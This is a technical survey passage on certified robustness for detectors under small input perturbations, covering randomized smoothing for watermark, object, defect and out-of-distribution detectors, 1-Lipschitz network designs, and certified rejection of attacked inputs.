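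With the threshold at 25 bits, both pictures are safe at R = 0.1. At R = 0.2, the watermarked picture counts towards the certified false negative rate, while the unmarked one is still safe from forgery. Lowering the threshold to 24 bits would make the watermarked picture safe at R = 0.2 but leave a smaller margin against forgery. Jiang and colleagues found this trade-off over whole test sets, where a lower threshold reduced the certified false negative rate and raised the certified false positive rate.

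They plot both rates against R. Adding Gaussian noise to the watermarked pictures during training lowered the certified false negative rate a great deal and the certified false positive rate slightly, with almost no loss of picture quality. On SSIM, a measure of similarity on which identical pictures score 1, watermarked pictures scored 0.941 against their originals with this training and 0.943 without it.

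The best noise level was in the middle of the range tested. A small σ makes R/σ large, so the lower bound comes from the worst few noisy copies, while a large σ degrades the decoding.

Because of the sampling ceiling, no change longer than 0.32 can be certified with 10,000 copies at σ = 0.1, so both certified error rates must be 100% beyond that length. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length, spread evenly over a picture, shifts each value by less than half a brightness step. The smoothed detector also withstood some much larger changes, including JPEG compression, but the certificate doesn't cover these.

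The certified false positive rate also needs to be measured on more images. Jiang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.83 to keep the unsmoothed detector's false positive rate below 1 in 10,000, though the rate would be about 1 in 6,000 if the bits of unmarked pictures matched by chance. A test on 1,000 unmarked images can't confirm a rate that low. Even if none of them failed, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean thousands of false alarms a day for a website that checks a million photographs daily.

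*RAW* (2024), a paper on another image watermark, sets the threshold with conformal prediction, which takes a percentile of the scores on known examples and guarantees an error rate on new examples from the same source. The known examples are watermarked pictures, so the method limits the share of watermarked pictures that the detector misses. This is normally called the false negative rate, though *RAW* describes the result as a guarantee on the false positive rate. Editing a picture breaks the assumption that it comes from the same source, so *RAW* uses randomized smoothing to cover small edits. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) uses the classification form of smoothing, which certifies a label instead of a score.

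### Object detection

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. The list has no fixed length or order, and noise can change both, so we can't take its median as we would for a single number. Chiang and colleagues therefore rewrite the list as a vector of fixed length. They represent each box by five numbers, four for the positions of its edges and one for its label, and fill unused places with infinity. They then smooth each number separately.

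The order of the boxes matters because if a dog appears in only some noisy copies, every box after it in the list moves by one place, and the median combines boxes from different objects. Chiang and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting the boxes by position and dividing them into bins, one for each combination of label and cell in a 3 by 3 grid. The dog can then shift only the boxes of other dogs in the same cell.

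A predicted box is certifiably correct if its label can't change and its overlap with the true box stays above 0.5 in the worst case. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Each edge has a lower and an upper bound, which gives 16 extreme boxes to check. For example, if a prediction matches a true box of 100 by 100 pixels and an attacker can move each edge by up to 10 pixels, the worst case is an 80 by 80 box, with an overlap of 0.64. The certificate fails when each edge can move by about 15 pixels. For an object 20 pixels wide, it fails at about 3 pixels.

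Chiang and colleagues tested the method on the YOLOv3 detector with the 5,000 MS-COCO test images. They placed a denoiser in front of the detector and used 2,000 noisy copies of each image, at σ = 0.25, to certify a radius of 0.36. Average precision (AP) combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct and the share of real objects found, over a range of confidence thresholds. Certified AP is a lower bound on AP under attack.

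| Version of YOLOv3 | AP without attack | Certified AP at radius 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.66% | none |
| Smoothed, no bins, sorted by confidence | 17.60% | 1.24% |
| Smoothed, bins by label and location, sorted by location | 32.04% | 4.18% |
| The same without the denoiser | 9.49% | 0.44% |

Even the best version loses a third of the original precision and guarantees very little of the rest. Two other detectors, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, started with slightly higher precision than YOLOv3 but had certified AP of only 1.67% and 1.54%.

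Certifying a box requires very consistent detections. At R = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, the upper bound is the 92.5th percentile. If a place in the vector is empty in more than 7.5% of noisy copies, its upper bound is infinite and an attacker might make the box disappear. Allowing for sampling error at the 99.999% confidence that Chiang and colleagues chose, the limit is closer to 5%. Few objects in a cluttered scene are likely to be detected that reliably under noise.

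The bound is probably also loose. Chiang and colleagues bound each edge of the box separately, so the worst-case box may combine four edge movements that no single attack could produce at once. When they attacked the smoothed detector within the same radius, recall (the share of real objects found) fell by only 1.1%. The attack was fairly weak, with 20 steps and 5 noisy copies per step, so a stronger one might have lowered recall further. Chiang and colleagues judge the certified precision far too low for practical use.

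### Certified AUC for industrial defects

Every certified error rate depends on the threshold, which makes detectors hard to compare. The AUC, a common summary that does not depend on a single threshold, is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024) proposes a certified version. At each threshold, an anomaly counts as detected, and a normal image as correctly accepted, only if its certified radius is large enough. The certified AUC is the area under the resulting curve of true positive rate against false positive rate.

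Cao and colleagues' detector, AdvRAD, uses a diffusion model trained only on pictures of faultless products. The model adds noise to a picture and removes it in a single step, which tends to repair any defect. The score is the difference between the original picture and the repaired one. To certify AdvRAD, Cao and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to the input. They report certified AUC for four product categories from MVTec AD, a collection of factory images.

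| Category | Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.125 | 99.9% | 97.8% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 66.5% | 47.3% | 28.8% | 12.4% |
| Grid | 0.125 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Grid | 0.25 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Toothbrush | 0.125 | 100% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 0% |
| Toothbrush | 0.25 | 100% | 99.4% | 98.1% | 91.7% |
| Wood | 0.125 | 98.3% | 94.0% | 84.8% | 0% |
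| Wood | 0.25 | 96.0% | 88.6% | 79.2% | 66.7% |

The zeros probably come from the sampling ceiling rather than a weakness of the detector. At σ = 0.125, a radius of 0.2 is 1.6σ, which cannot be certified with about 120 copies or fewer at a failure probability of 0.001. The four categories are also among the easier of the collection's 15. Without attack or smoothing, AdvRAD's AUC is at least 98.3% on each of them, compared with an average of 93.9% over all 15 and 73.8% on carpets.

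The theorem behind the table has an error. Cao and colleagues claim that if more than half of the noisy copies score above a threshold, the average score is also above it, and stays above it for any perturbation within the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). This is false even without an attack. If 60% of copies score 1.1 and 40% score 0, most are above a threshold of 1, but the average is 0.66. The claim is true of the median, so the radii are valid for a median-smoothed AdvRAD, but Cao and colleagues describe predicting with the average. The certified AUC of the median version might differ from the table's by an amount that depends on how skewed the scores are.

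*Fortifying Time Series* (2026) avoids the problem by using a percentile of the anomaly score from the start. Its method adds Gaussian noise to copies of a recorded series, denoises them, scores them with any existing anomaly detector and sorts the scores. Like Chiang and colleagues' method, it needs no retraining. Its certificate uses a distance designed for time series instead of the l2 norm.

### Guaranteed AUC for unfamiliar inputs

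An out-of-distribution detector detects inputs unlike anything in a classifier's training data, such as a house number shown to a network that recognises animals and vehicles. Commonly, it flags an input when the classifier's confidence in its top class is low. An attacker tries to evade it by altering an unfamiliar input to make the classifier confident.

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so an average has a usable bound. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, prove one for inputs whose average confidence p is above one half. Under any change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p), the average confidence is at most

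p + √(2/π)Φ⁻¹(p).

For p = 0.6, this gives 0.80. Above about p = 0.66, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Chiang and colleagues use a tighter formula for bounded averages, which gives 0.69 for p = 0.6 and never exceeds 1.

Franco and colleagues use their bound to compute what they call a guaranteed AUC. Their system, DISTRO, puts a diffusion denoiser in front of an existing classifier and adds a second network that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They treated CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and tested 1,000 images from each of several other collections, with 10,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.12. The guaranteed AUC was 88.97% for DISTRO, 52.36% for the same system without the denoiser, and 48.86% for an ordinary classifier. Without smoothing or attack, all three had AUCs between 94% and 99%.

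The 88.97% does not hold at any fixed radius, so it is not a guarantee in the sense of Cao and colleagues' certified AUC. Each input has its own radius, and any radius above zero counts. Franco and colleagues also apply the upper bound to familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. The bound rises steadily with p, so it ranks inputs in the same order as their confidence before any attack. They also assign a score of 0 to every input with p of one half or less, as if no attacker could raise it, but for an unfamiliar input with p = 0.4, the theory allows a change of length σ to raise the average confidence to as much as 0.77.

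Their figure therefore measures how well the smoothed confidence separates unaltered inputs, which is useful but gives little information about performance under attack. Another system in their comparison, ATOM, got 97.15% on the same measure, although smoothing could not certify the correct class for any familiar image. Franco and colleagues also report a guarantee for a fixed budget, which lets an attacker change each pixel value of an unfamiliar image by up to 0.01. DISTRO's AUC under that guarantee is 59.53%.

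### Why anomaly detectors tolerate little noise

For the bottles in Cao and colleagues' test, doubling σ from 0.125 to 0.25 reduced the AUC from 99.9% to 66.5%, even without an attack. They explain that Gaussian noise can hide the features that make a product anomalous. A defect may be a scratch a few pixels wide, whereas the object in a photograph usually fills much of the picture, and a classifier can recognise it from many parts at once.

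A small defect allows only small certified radii, whatever the certification method. Suppose a scratch covers 100 pixels and changes all three colour values of each by 0.1. The l2 distance between the scratched picture and the clean one is then √300 × 0.1 = 1.73. If a detector raises an alarm on the scratched picture but not on the clean one, its decision must flip somewhere between them, so the evasion radius of the scratched picture and the forgery radius of the clean one add up to at most 1.73.

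Noise also makes the scratch harder to detect. On the 256 by 256 pictures that Cao and colleagues use, noise at σ = 0.25 has an l2 norm of about 111, or 64 times that of the scratch. A detector that knew exactly where the scratch was and what it looked like could still find it by ignoring the noise everywhere else, but an anomaly detector has to search the whole picture for defects it has never seen.

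Denoising greatly helps smoothed classifiers, but in a defect detector it can remove the defect along with the noise. Cao and colleagues showed this by placing a diffusion denoiser in front of CFA, an accurate existing detector, and testing it on toothbrush images under an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 2/255.

| Denoising steps | AUC without attack | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|
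| 5 | 93.6% | 32.2% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 50.6% |
| 300 | 36.4% | 19.7% |

A few steps left most of the attack in place, and many steps erased the defects. AdvRAD avoids this problem by comparing the repaired picture with the original, so a removed defect raises the score. The comparison still depends on the defect being visible in the noisy input, and a large σ may hide it.

Denoising interferes less with out-of-distribution detection because the unfamiliar object often fills the picture. An image of a house number still shows the number after one step of denoising, and in Franco and colleagues' tests the denoiser left the AUC on unaltered images almost unchanged.

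## Certificates from a bound on how fast the score can change

Lipschitz methods limit how fast a detector's score can change, so a single run of the detector, with no added noise, gives a certified radius. Smoothing needs thousands of runs per input, and its noise can hide the small defects that an anomaly detector is meant to find.

### From a rate of change to a radius

A score s has Lipschitz constant L if, for every input x and every change δ,

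|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖₂.

An attacker who has to move the score by its whole margin therefore needs a change of length at least margin/L. With threshold t, the certified radius is

R = |s(x) − t| / L,

for evasion and forgery alike. For a linear detector, L is the length of the weight vector and the radius is exact. For other detectors the true radius may be larger, because the score may change more slowly than L near x.

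Some detectors compute one score per class and pick the highest. Here L limits how far the whole list of scores can move, measured by its l2 norm, and the radius is

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

The √2 appears because an attacker can lower one score and raise another at the same time. Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3 and L = 1. Lowering the first by 1 and raising the second by 1 makes both equal to 4 and moves the score vector by √(1² + 1²) = 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. Lowering only the first score would take a movement of 2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, states the same kind of certificate for all p-norms, including l2.

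A detector with a single score doesn't need the √2 in the general formula. A classifier can sometimes certify a larger radius than that formula gives, too, by treating the gap between each pair of classes as a single score with its own Lipschitz constant and taking the smallest resulting radius, as *LipNeXt* describes.

The same reasoning extends smoothing to many classes. If p is a class's vote share, Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, so Brau and colleagues bound the rate of change of the gap between two classes by 2/σ. Dividing the gap by this rate gives Cohen and colleagues' multiclass radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the two largest vote shares. The factor is 2 instead of √2 because the argument bounds each class's vote separately.

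### Why ordinary networks get tiny radii

A network applies its layers one after another, so the product of their Lipschitz constants is a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU units have constant 1, so they leave the product unchanged.

Ten layers, each with spectral norm 2, give L = 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a classifier built from them has a margin of 10, its certified radius is 10/(√2 × 1,024) = 0.007. In an image, this is a change of less than two brightness steps in one colour value of one pixel.

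The product of the spectral norms is often far too large because the change that one layer stretches most may be stretched less, or even shrunk, by the next. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With five such pairs, the product grows to 1,024 while the true constant is still 1.

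Ordinary training also produces scores that really change fast, so a better estimate of L would not be enough. Brau and colleagues followed the margin of ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, as they moved a CIFAR-10 picture towards the decision boundary. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average rate of roughly 146 per unit. On the same picture, a 1-Lipschitz network (one with L = 1) had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34. Béthune and colleagues saw the same effect in conventional networks trained on five two-dimensional toy datasets, where the steepest slope at a training point was between 27 and 1,421.

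Convex relaxation was an early way to get tighter bounds for ReLU networks. Wong and Kolter (2017) replaced the graph of each ReLU unit, over the range of values the unit can receive, with a triangle that contains it. The relaxed network can produce every output that the real one can produce under attack, and some others, but finding its worst output is much easier. If the decision stays the same even for that output, the certificate is sound. Wong and Kolter also trained networks to improve this bound. Brau and colleagues judge that such relaxations take less computation than exact verification but are still too slow for real-time systems. Zhang and colleagues name smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for l2 perturbations today.

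### Building layers that never stretch

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network, at any depth. Spectral normalisation ensures this by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm. But a matrix that preserves length in one direction may shrink the signal in others. Ten layers that each halve the signal in some direction reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. The network can then make little use of that information, and its margins stay small.

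Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they preserve every length. One way to make a matrix M nearly orthogonal is Björck's iteration, which repeatedly replaces M with

(3/2)M − (1/2)MMᵀM.

This pulls all the matrix's stretching factors towards 1. A factor of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps.

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where the designer imposes the constraint. A penalty during training only brings the weights close to orthogonal, so it doesn't guarantee L = 1. A formula that turns any unconstrained matrix into an orthogonal one enforces the constraint exactly, but training has to evaluate it at every step. The third approach starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the training algorithm so that each update keeps them orthogonal. *LipNeXt* takes this approach, but approximates the expensive part of each update with a few matrix multiplications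 and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

Convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels, are harder to constrain. *LipNeXt* proves that a convolution of a single channel (with opposite edges of the picture joined) preserves every length only if it shifts the picture, possibly reversing the sign of every pixel value. Its network therefore has no convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in four directions, and mixes them again. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

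ReLU satisfies the constraint but loses information by setting negative values to zero. Designers often replace it with GroupSort, which preserves the l2 norm because it only sorts the values within small groups. *LipNeXt* instead takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged.

Networks that meet these constraints can still approximate a wide range of functions. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLU units and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The result covers functions with a single output, such as a detector's score, and whether it extends to several outputs is an open question.

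### Why attention does not fit

Transformers, the design behind most large language models, divide an input into pieces called tokens. Attention, their central operation, replaces each token with a weighted average over all the tokens, with weights that depend on products of pairs of tokens. Because attention multiplies the input by itself, there is no limit on how fast its output can change.

To see why, suppose the tokens are three numbers, q, c and −c, and all trained weights are 1. At q = 0 the three tokens get equal weight, so the new value of the first token is 0. A slight change in q moves that value (2c² + 1)/3 times as far, which is 67 times for c = 10 and 6,667 times for c = 100, so no single constant bounds this ratio for every c. Limiting the size of the tokens would give a finite constant, but it would grow with the square of the limit.

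Replacing the dot products in attention with squared distances between tokens makes attention Lipschitz, but the known bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. *LipShiFT* (2025) notes that a tight bound is therefore hard to get in practice, and it replaces attention with channel shifts, much as *LipNeXt* does. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

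### Accuracy under the constraint

Rescaling a score and its threshold to make L = 1 doesn't change any certified radius, so constraining L makes a detector robust only if training also produces large margins. A common method penalises every training example whose margin is below √2 times the desired radius. The penalty leaves the network less freedom to fit difficult examples, so accuracy on unaltered inputs falls.

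*LipNeXt* reports the highest certified accuracies for Lipschitz networks. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results with those of two earlier designs, AOL and BRONet.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Unaltered images | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
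| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Extra training images from a diffusion model help more than extra parameters, especially at the larger radii. Without these images, the bigger LipNeXt is better on unaltered images but worse at radius 0.42, which *LipNeXt* attributes to overfitting on a small dataset. When the generated images are added, the largest LipNeXt beats BRONet by only 1.3 points at that radius, despite having more than seven times as many parameters. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training data added about 5% to certified accuracy.

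On ImageNet, the best LipNeXt has two billion parameters. One version, trained for radius 0.14, classifies 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and certifies 41.2%. A second version, trained for radius 1, classifies 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4%. Training for the larger radius thus lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points, and unconstrained networks have long exceeded 80%. *LipNeXt* reports a gain of 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks at radius 1, but the earlier network in that comparison had 51 million parameters. At radius 0.14, BRONet certified 40.7% with 86 million parameters and generated images, half a point less than LipNeXt, which did not use generated images.

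### Learning the distance to normal data

The ideal 1-Lipschitz score for an anomaly detector is the signed distance to the edge of the normal region. It changes at a rate of exactly 1, so the certified radius at a threshold of zero equals the true radius. Béthune and colleagues train a network on only normal examples to approximate this distance.

The network needs something to contrast with normal data, so Béthune and colleagues generate artificial anomalies:

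1. Draw random points from a large box around the data. For images, the box contains every possible picture, and almost all of the points look like static.
2. Train a 1-Lipschitz network f to give normal examples (y = 1) high scores and the random points (y = −1) low scores.
3. Move random points towards the current boundary. The score estimates a point's distance from the boundary, and the slope of the score gives the direction.
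4. Train again with the moved points, and repeat.

The loss for each example is

λ·max(0, m − y·f(x)) − y·f(x).

The first term, with weight λ, penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or within m of it. The second pushes the scores of the two groups as far apart as the constraint allows. Béthune and colleagues prove that the best possible network under this loss approximates the signed distance if the artificial anomalies fill the space around the normal data, which no finite sample can do in thousands of dimensions. If training falls short of this optimum, the detector is less accurate and its radii may be too small, but the radii are still sound because soundness depends only on the Lipschitz constant.

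Computing the certified AUC takes no extra runs of the detector. At radius r, an attacker can lower the score of a normal input and raise the score of an anomaly by at most r each. The detector still ranks the pair correctly if the normal input originally scored more than 2r higher, and the certified AUC is the share of such pairs. If the attacker can alter only the anomalies, the same figure holds at twice the radius.

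Béthune and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They treated each class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies.

| Normal class | No attack | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.06 | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average | 95.5% | 93.2% | 89.9% | 78.4% | 57.5% |
| Digit 0 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
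| Digit 2 | 90.6% | 85.3% | 78.2% | 53.1% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-10, average | 57.4% | 53.1% | 48.8% | 38.4% | 22.5% |

On MNIST, the detector matches Deep SVDD, a standard neural anomaly detector that has an average AUC of 94.8% but no certificate. On CIFAR-10, where Deep SVDD gets 64.8%, the certified detector is only slightly better than guessing even without an attack, so there is little robustness to certify. When it was trained on cats, with dogs as the anomalies, its AUC was barely 55%. Béthune and colleagues suspect that the l2 norm is the cause, since two pictures of cats can be further apart in pixel values than a picture of a cat and one of a dog.

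The method does better on tables of measurements, which often have only a few dozen columns. Over 19 datasets its average rank was 7.1 out of 15 methods, while the best method, isolation forests, averaged 4.5. It came second on heart-monitoring data, with an AUC of 95.0%. But on a network-intrusion dataset its AUC averaged 67.5%, with a standard deviation of 37 points between runs, while isolation forests reached 99.96%.

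### An object detector with constrained layers

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) applies the constraint to SSD, an object detector that predicts in one pass the class scores and box positions at many places in a picture. It replaces most of SSD's layers, including those that compute the class scores, with 1-Lipschitz versions. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the layers, which improves accuracy but raises the Lipschitz constant.

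They attacked the detectors on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, with changes of l2 norm up to 3. Spread evenly over a 300 by 300 picture, a change of norm 3 shifts each colour value by about 1.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. The figures are average precision, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5.

| Detector | No attack | Attack that removes boxes | Attack that adds false boxes | Attack on box positions |
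|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| SLipSSD | 65.1% | 19.5% | 24.1% | 16.4% |
| LipSSD | 56.6% | 37.4% | 41.4% | 33.2% |

LipSSD lost much less precision on KITTI, a set of driving scenes with only three classes. Without an attack, its precision was 76.8%, compared with 79.8% for SSD. Under an attack of length 1 on box positions, its precision was 70.4%, compared with 27.5% for SSD. LipSSD took about twice as long to train as SSD but runs just as fast.

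All the figures for performance under attack come from particular attacks, so they give only an upper bound on the true robustness. Lébé and colleagues state that LipSSD is not a certified detector. They left the layers that predict box positions unconstrained because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can predict them. The known Lipschitz constant for the class scores therefore puts no useful limit on how far an attacker can move a box.

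The final steps of detection are another obstacle. SSD discards boxes with low scores, and where several boxes overlap it keeps only the one with the highest score. If two overlapping boxes have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the reported box jumps from one position to the other. A certificate would have to cover these steps as well as the overlap with the true box.

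Lébé and colleagues cite a simpler case, a runway detector that Nirala and Sarkar certified on crops of 128 by 128 pixels, but for l∞ perturbations. For l2 perturbations, Lébé and colleagues cite Chiang and colleagues' median smoothing.

### Lipschitz networks compared with smoothing

The table uses the best results from *LipNeXt* and from Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothed classifiers.

| | Lipschitz network | Randomized smoothing |
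|---|---|---|
| Runs per certificate | 1 | typically 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Chance of a false certificate | none in exact arithmetic | at most α, usually 0.1% |
| Existing detector | needs a new design and training | can stay as it is, but usually needs noise training or a denoiser |
| CIFAR-10 certified accuracy | 55.8% at radius 0.42 | 62.8% at radius 0.5 |
| ImageNet certified accuracy, radius 1.0 | 22.4% | 64% |

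Smoothing is clearly more accurate at these radii, and the gap on ImageNet is far larger than the sampling error in the 64%. *LipNeXt* notes that smoothing takes so much computation that most evaluations of it have used 1,000 images or fewer.

Lipschitz networks certify decisions faster than randomized smoothing does. Once the network has computed its scores, the certificate takes one subtraction and one division, so a detector of live network traffic could attach a radius to every decision. The radius applies to the network actually in use rather than a smoothed version of it, and it isn't limited by the number of samples. The detector also never has to abstain because a vote was too close. Rounding errors can still make the computed radius too large.

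For a defect detector, adding no noise may matter more than speed, because a faint scratch then reaches the network intact. But a 1-Lipschitz score can differ between the scratched picture and the clean one by at most the l2 distance between them, which is small for a faint scratch. The network has to detect the scratch from that small difference, while ordinary variation between faultless products may change the score much more.

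## Guaranteed rejection of attacked inputs

A Lipschitz network gives a certified radius with every answer for almost no extra computation, and a system can use that radius to decide whether to answer. This can provide certified attack rejection, a guarantee that the system rejects every input where an attacker has flipped the classifier's answer with a change of at most ε. Rejected inputs go to a fallback, such as a human reviewer or a second identity check.

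### Refusing inputs with a small radius

The basic rule is to refuse every input whose certified radius is below ε. Suppose an attacker moves a clean input x by less than ε, to x̂, and the system accepts x̂. The certified radius at x̂ is then at least ε, so every input closer than ε gets the same answer as x̂. The original x is one of these inputs, so the attack did not flip the answer. The system never needs to see x, and the proof works for a radius from any sound method. (To cover attacks of length exactly ε, the system must also refuse a radius of exactly ε.)

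Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, stated this rule for their convex relaxation of ReLU networks, which they tested on l∞ perturbations. They note that the rule catches every attack within the budget but also flags some clean inputs, and that an accepted answer can still be wrong if the classifier misclassified the original input.

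The linear detector with weights (3, 4) and threshold 5, now treated as the classifier to protect, illustrates the false alarms. Its radius at any input is the distance to the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. With ε = 1, the rule refuses every input within 1 of that line, on either side. The input (1.2, 1.4) scores 9.2 and lies 0.84 from the line. An attacker with a budget of 1 can push it 0.16 past the line, and the system will refuse the result. But the system also refuses the unaltered input, because 0.84 is less than 1.

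The basic rule therefore refuses every clean input that an attacker could flip within ε, and any other whose certificate is too weak. Its false positive rate is at most one minus the certified accuracy at radius ε, because the system accepts and correctly answers every test image that counts towards that accuracy. The largest LipNeXt network certified 68.6% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.28, so it would refuse at most 31.4% of clean images at that radius. Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothed classifier certified 62.8% at radius 0.5 and would refuse at most 37.2%.

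An attacker can still cause refusals under this guarantee. In the linear example, the system accepts an input that lies 1.5 from the line but refuses it after a push of 0.6 towards the line. Only inputs with a radius of at least 2ε are safe from forced refusals as well as flipped answers. This matters when the fallback can cause harm, as when a self-driving car stops in traffic.

### The opposite guarantee

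A designer more concerned about false alarms than missed attacks may want a guarantee that the detector never rejects a clean input. A detector can satisfy this guarantee by accepting everything, just as it can guarantee rejection of attacked inputs by rejecting everything, so the true positive rate is needed to judge it. Zhang and colleagues attribute a guarantee of this kind to the Certifiable Taboo Trap, a detector that Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection*. Shumailov and colleagues instead describe it as guaranteed detection of attacks of certain l∞ sizes, assuming that training and test data come from the same distribution.

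In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, two versions of the detector refused between 1.1% and 6.4% of clean images and, on CIFAR-10, caught only 24.3% and 16.6% of attacks with an l2 norm of 0.01. A guarantee about clean inputs that rests on an assumption about the data may fail on new data, whereas the proof of the basic rule requires no assumption about where inputs come from.

### Why detection is not much easier than classification

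Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, with unlimited computation, detecting that an image has been tampered with can be easier than recognising what it originally showed by at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

He calls a system robust at an input x, up to distance ε, if it answers x correctly and either refuses or correctly answers every altered version within ε. A refusal of the unaltered x counts as an error, which rules out the detector that refuses everything. From any such system, he builds a classifier that never refuses and that withstands attacks of length ε/2:

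1. Run the system on the received input x̂. If it answers, return the answer.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the answer for that one.

The search always succeeds, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find another input x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The system accepts x′, so by assumption its answer there is correct. Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

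The search is far too slow to run for a neural network. The construction is still useful for checking published claims, because it needs no extra training data and current evidence suggests that a shortage of data, rather than computation, limits the robustness of classifiers. Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors that had been tested only against attacks. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another was reported to work on MNIST digits at a budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Tramèr attributes most of these claims to testing with a few fixed attacks instead of attacks designed against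 the detector.

He also proved the converse, which gives a second usable rule. A system that refuses inputs with a radius below ε/2, rather than ε, still protects every clean input it accepts. Suppose it accepts both a clean input x and an attacked version x̂ less than ε away. Their midpoint is less than ε/2 from each, so it gets the same answer as both x and x̂, and those two answers must agree.

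This half-radius rule causes fewer false alarms. With the largest LipNeXt network and ε = 0.28, the system would refuse at most 18.3% of clean images instead of 31.4%, because the bound now depends on certified accuracy at radius 0.14. But the rule does not protect inputs that the system would refuse when clean, and an attacker who can choose which stop sign to alter would look for one of these. In the linear example with ε = 1, an attacker can move such an input from 0.2 on one side of the line to 0.8 on the other, where the system accepts it with the opposite answer, whereas the basic rule refuses it at both positions.

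Tramèr considers his check less meaningful for certified systems, because unlimited computation would clearly help there. It would make it possible to certify any robust classifier by checking every point around an input. Even so, the best results he found fit the factor of two closely. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for l∞ changes of up to 4/255. The system in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami et al., 2021), which learns to classify and to abstain at the same time, certified 37% at 8/255. When the budgets were doubled, the classifier certified 33% at 8/255 and the system that can abstain certified 32% at 16/255.

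### The same rule stated through margins

Zhang and colleagues approach the problem through the classifier's margin, in a preprint of October 2026. They ask how confident a classifier can be about an input that an attacker has just pushed across a decision boundary. Let q be the margin between the two highest class scores. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, then for every attack of length at most ε that flips the answer,

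q(x̂) ≤ cLε − q(x),

where c is √2 for the l2 norm. The reason is that the class that wins at x leads the class that wins at x̂ by at least q(x) before the attack, and trails it by at least q(x̂) afterwards. The attack has to move the gap between these two scores by at least q(x) + q(x̂), and it can move that gap by at most cLε.

For example, with L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the attacker can move the gap by 0.71. If the original input had a margin of 0.4, an altered input that gets a different answer has a margin of at most 0.31. A higher margin on the received input then proves that no attack within the budget produced the answer.

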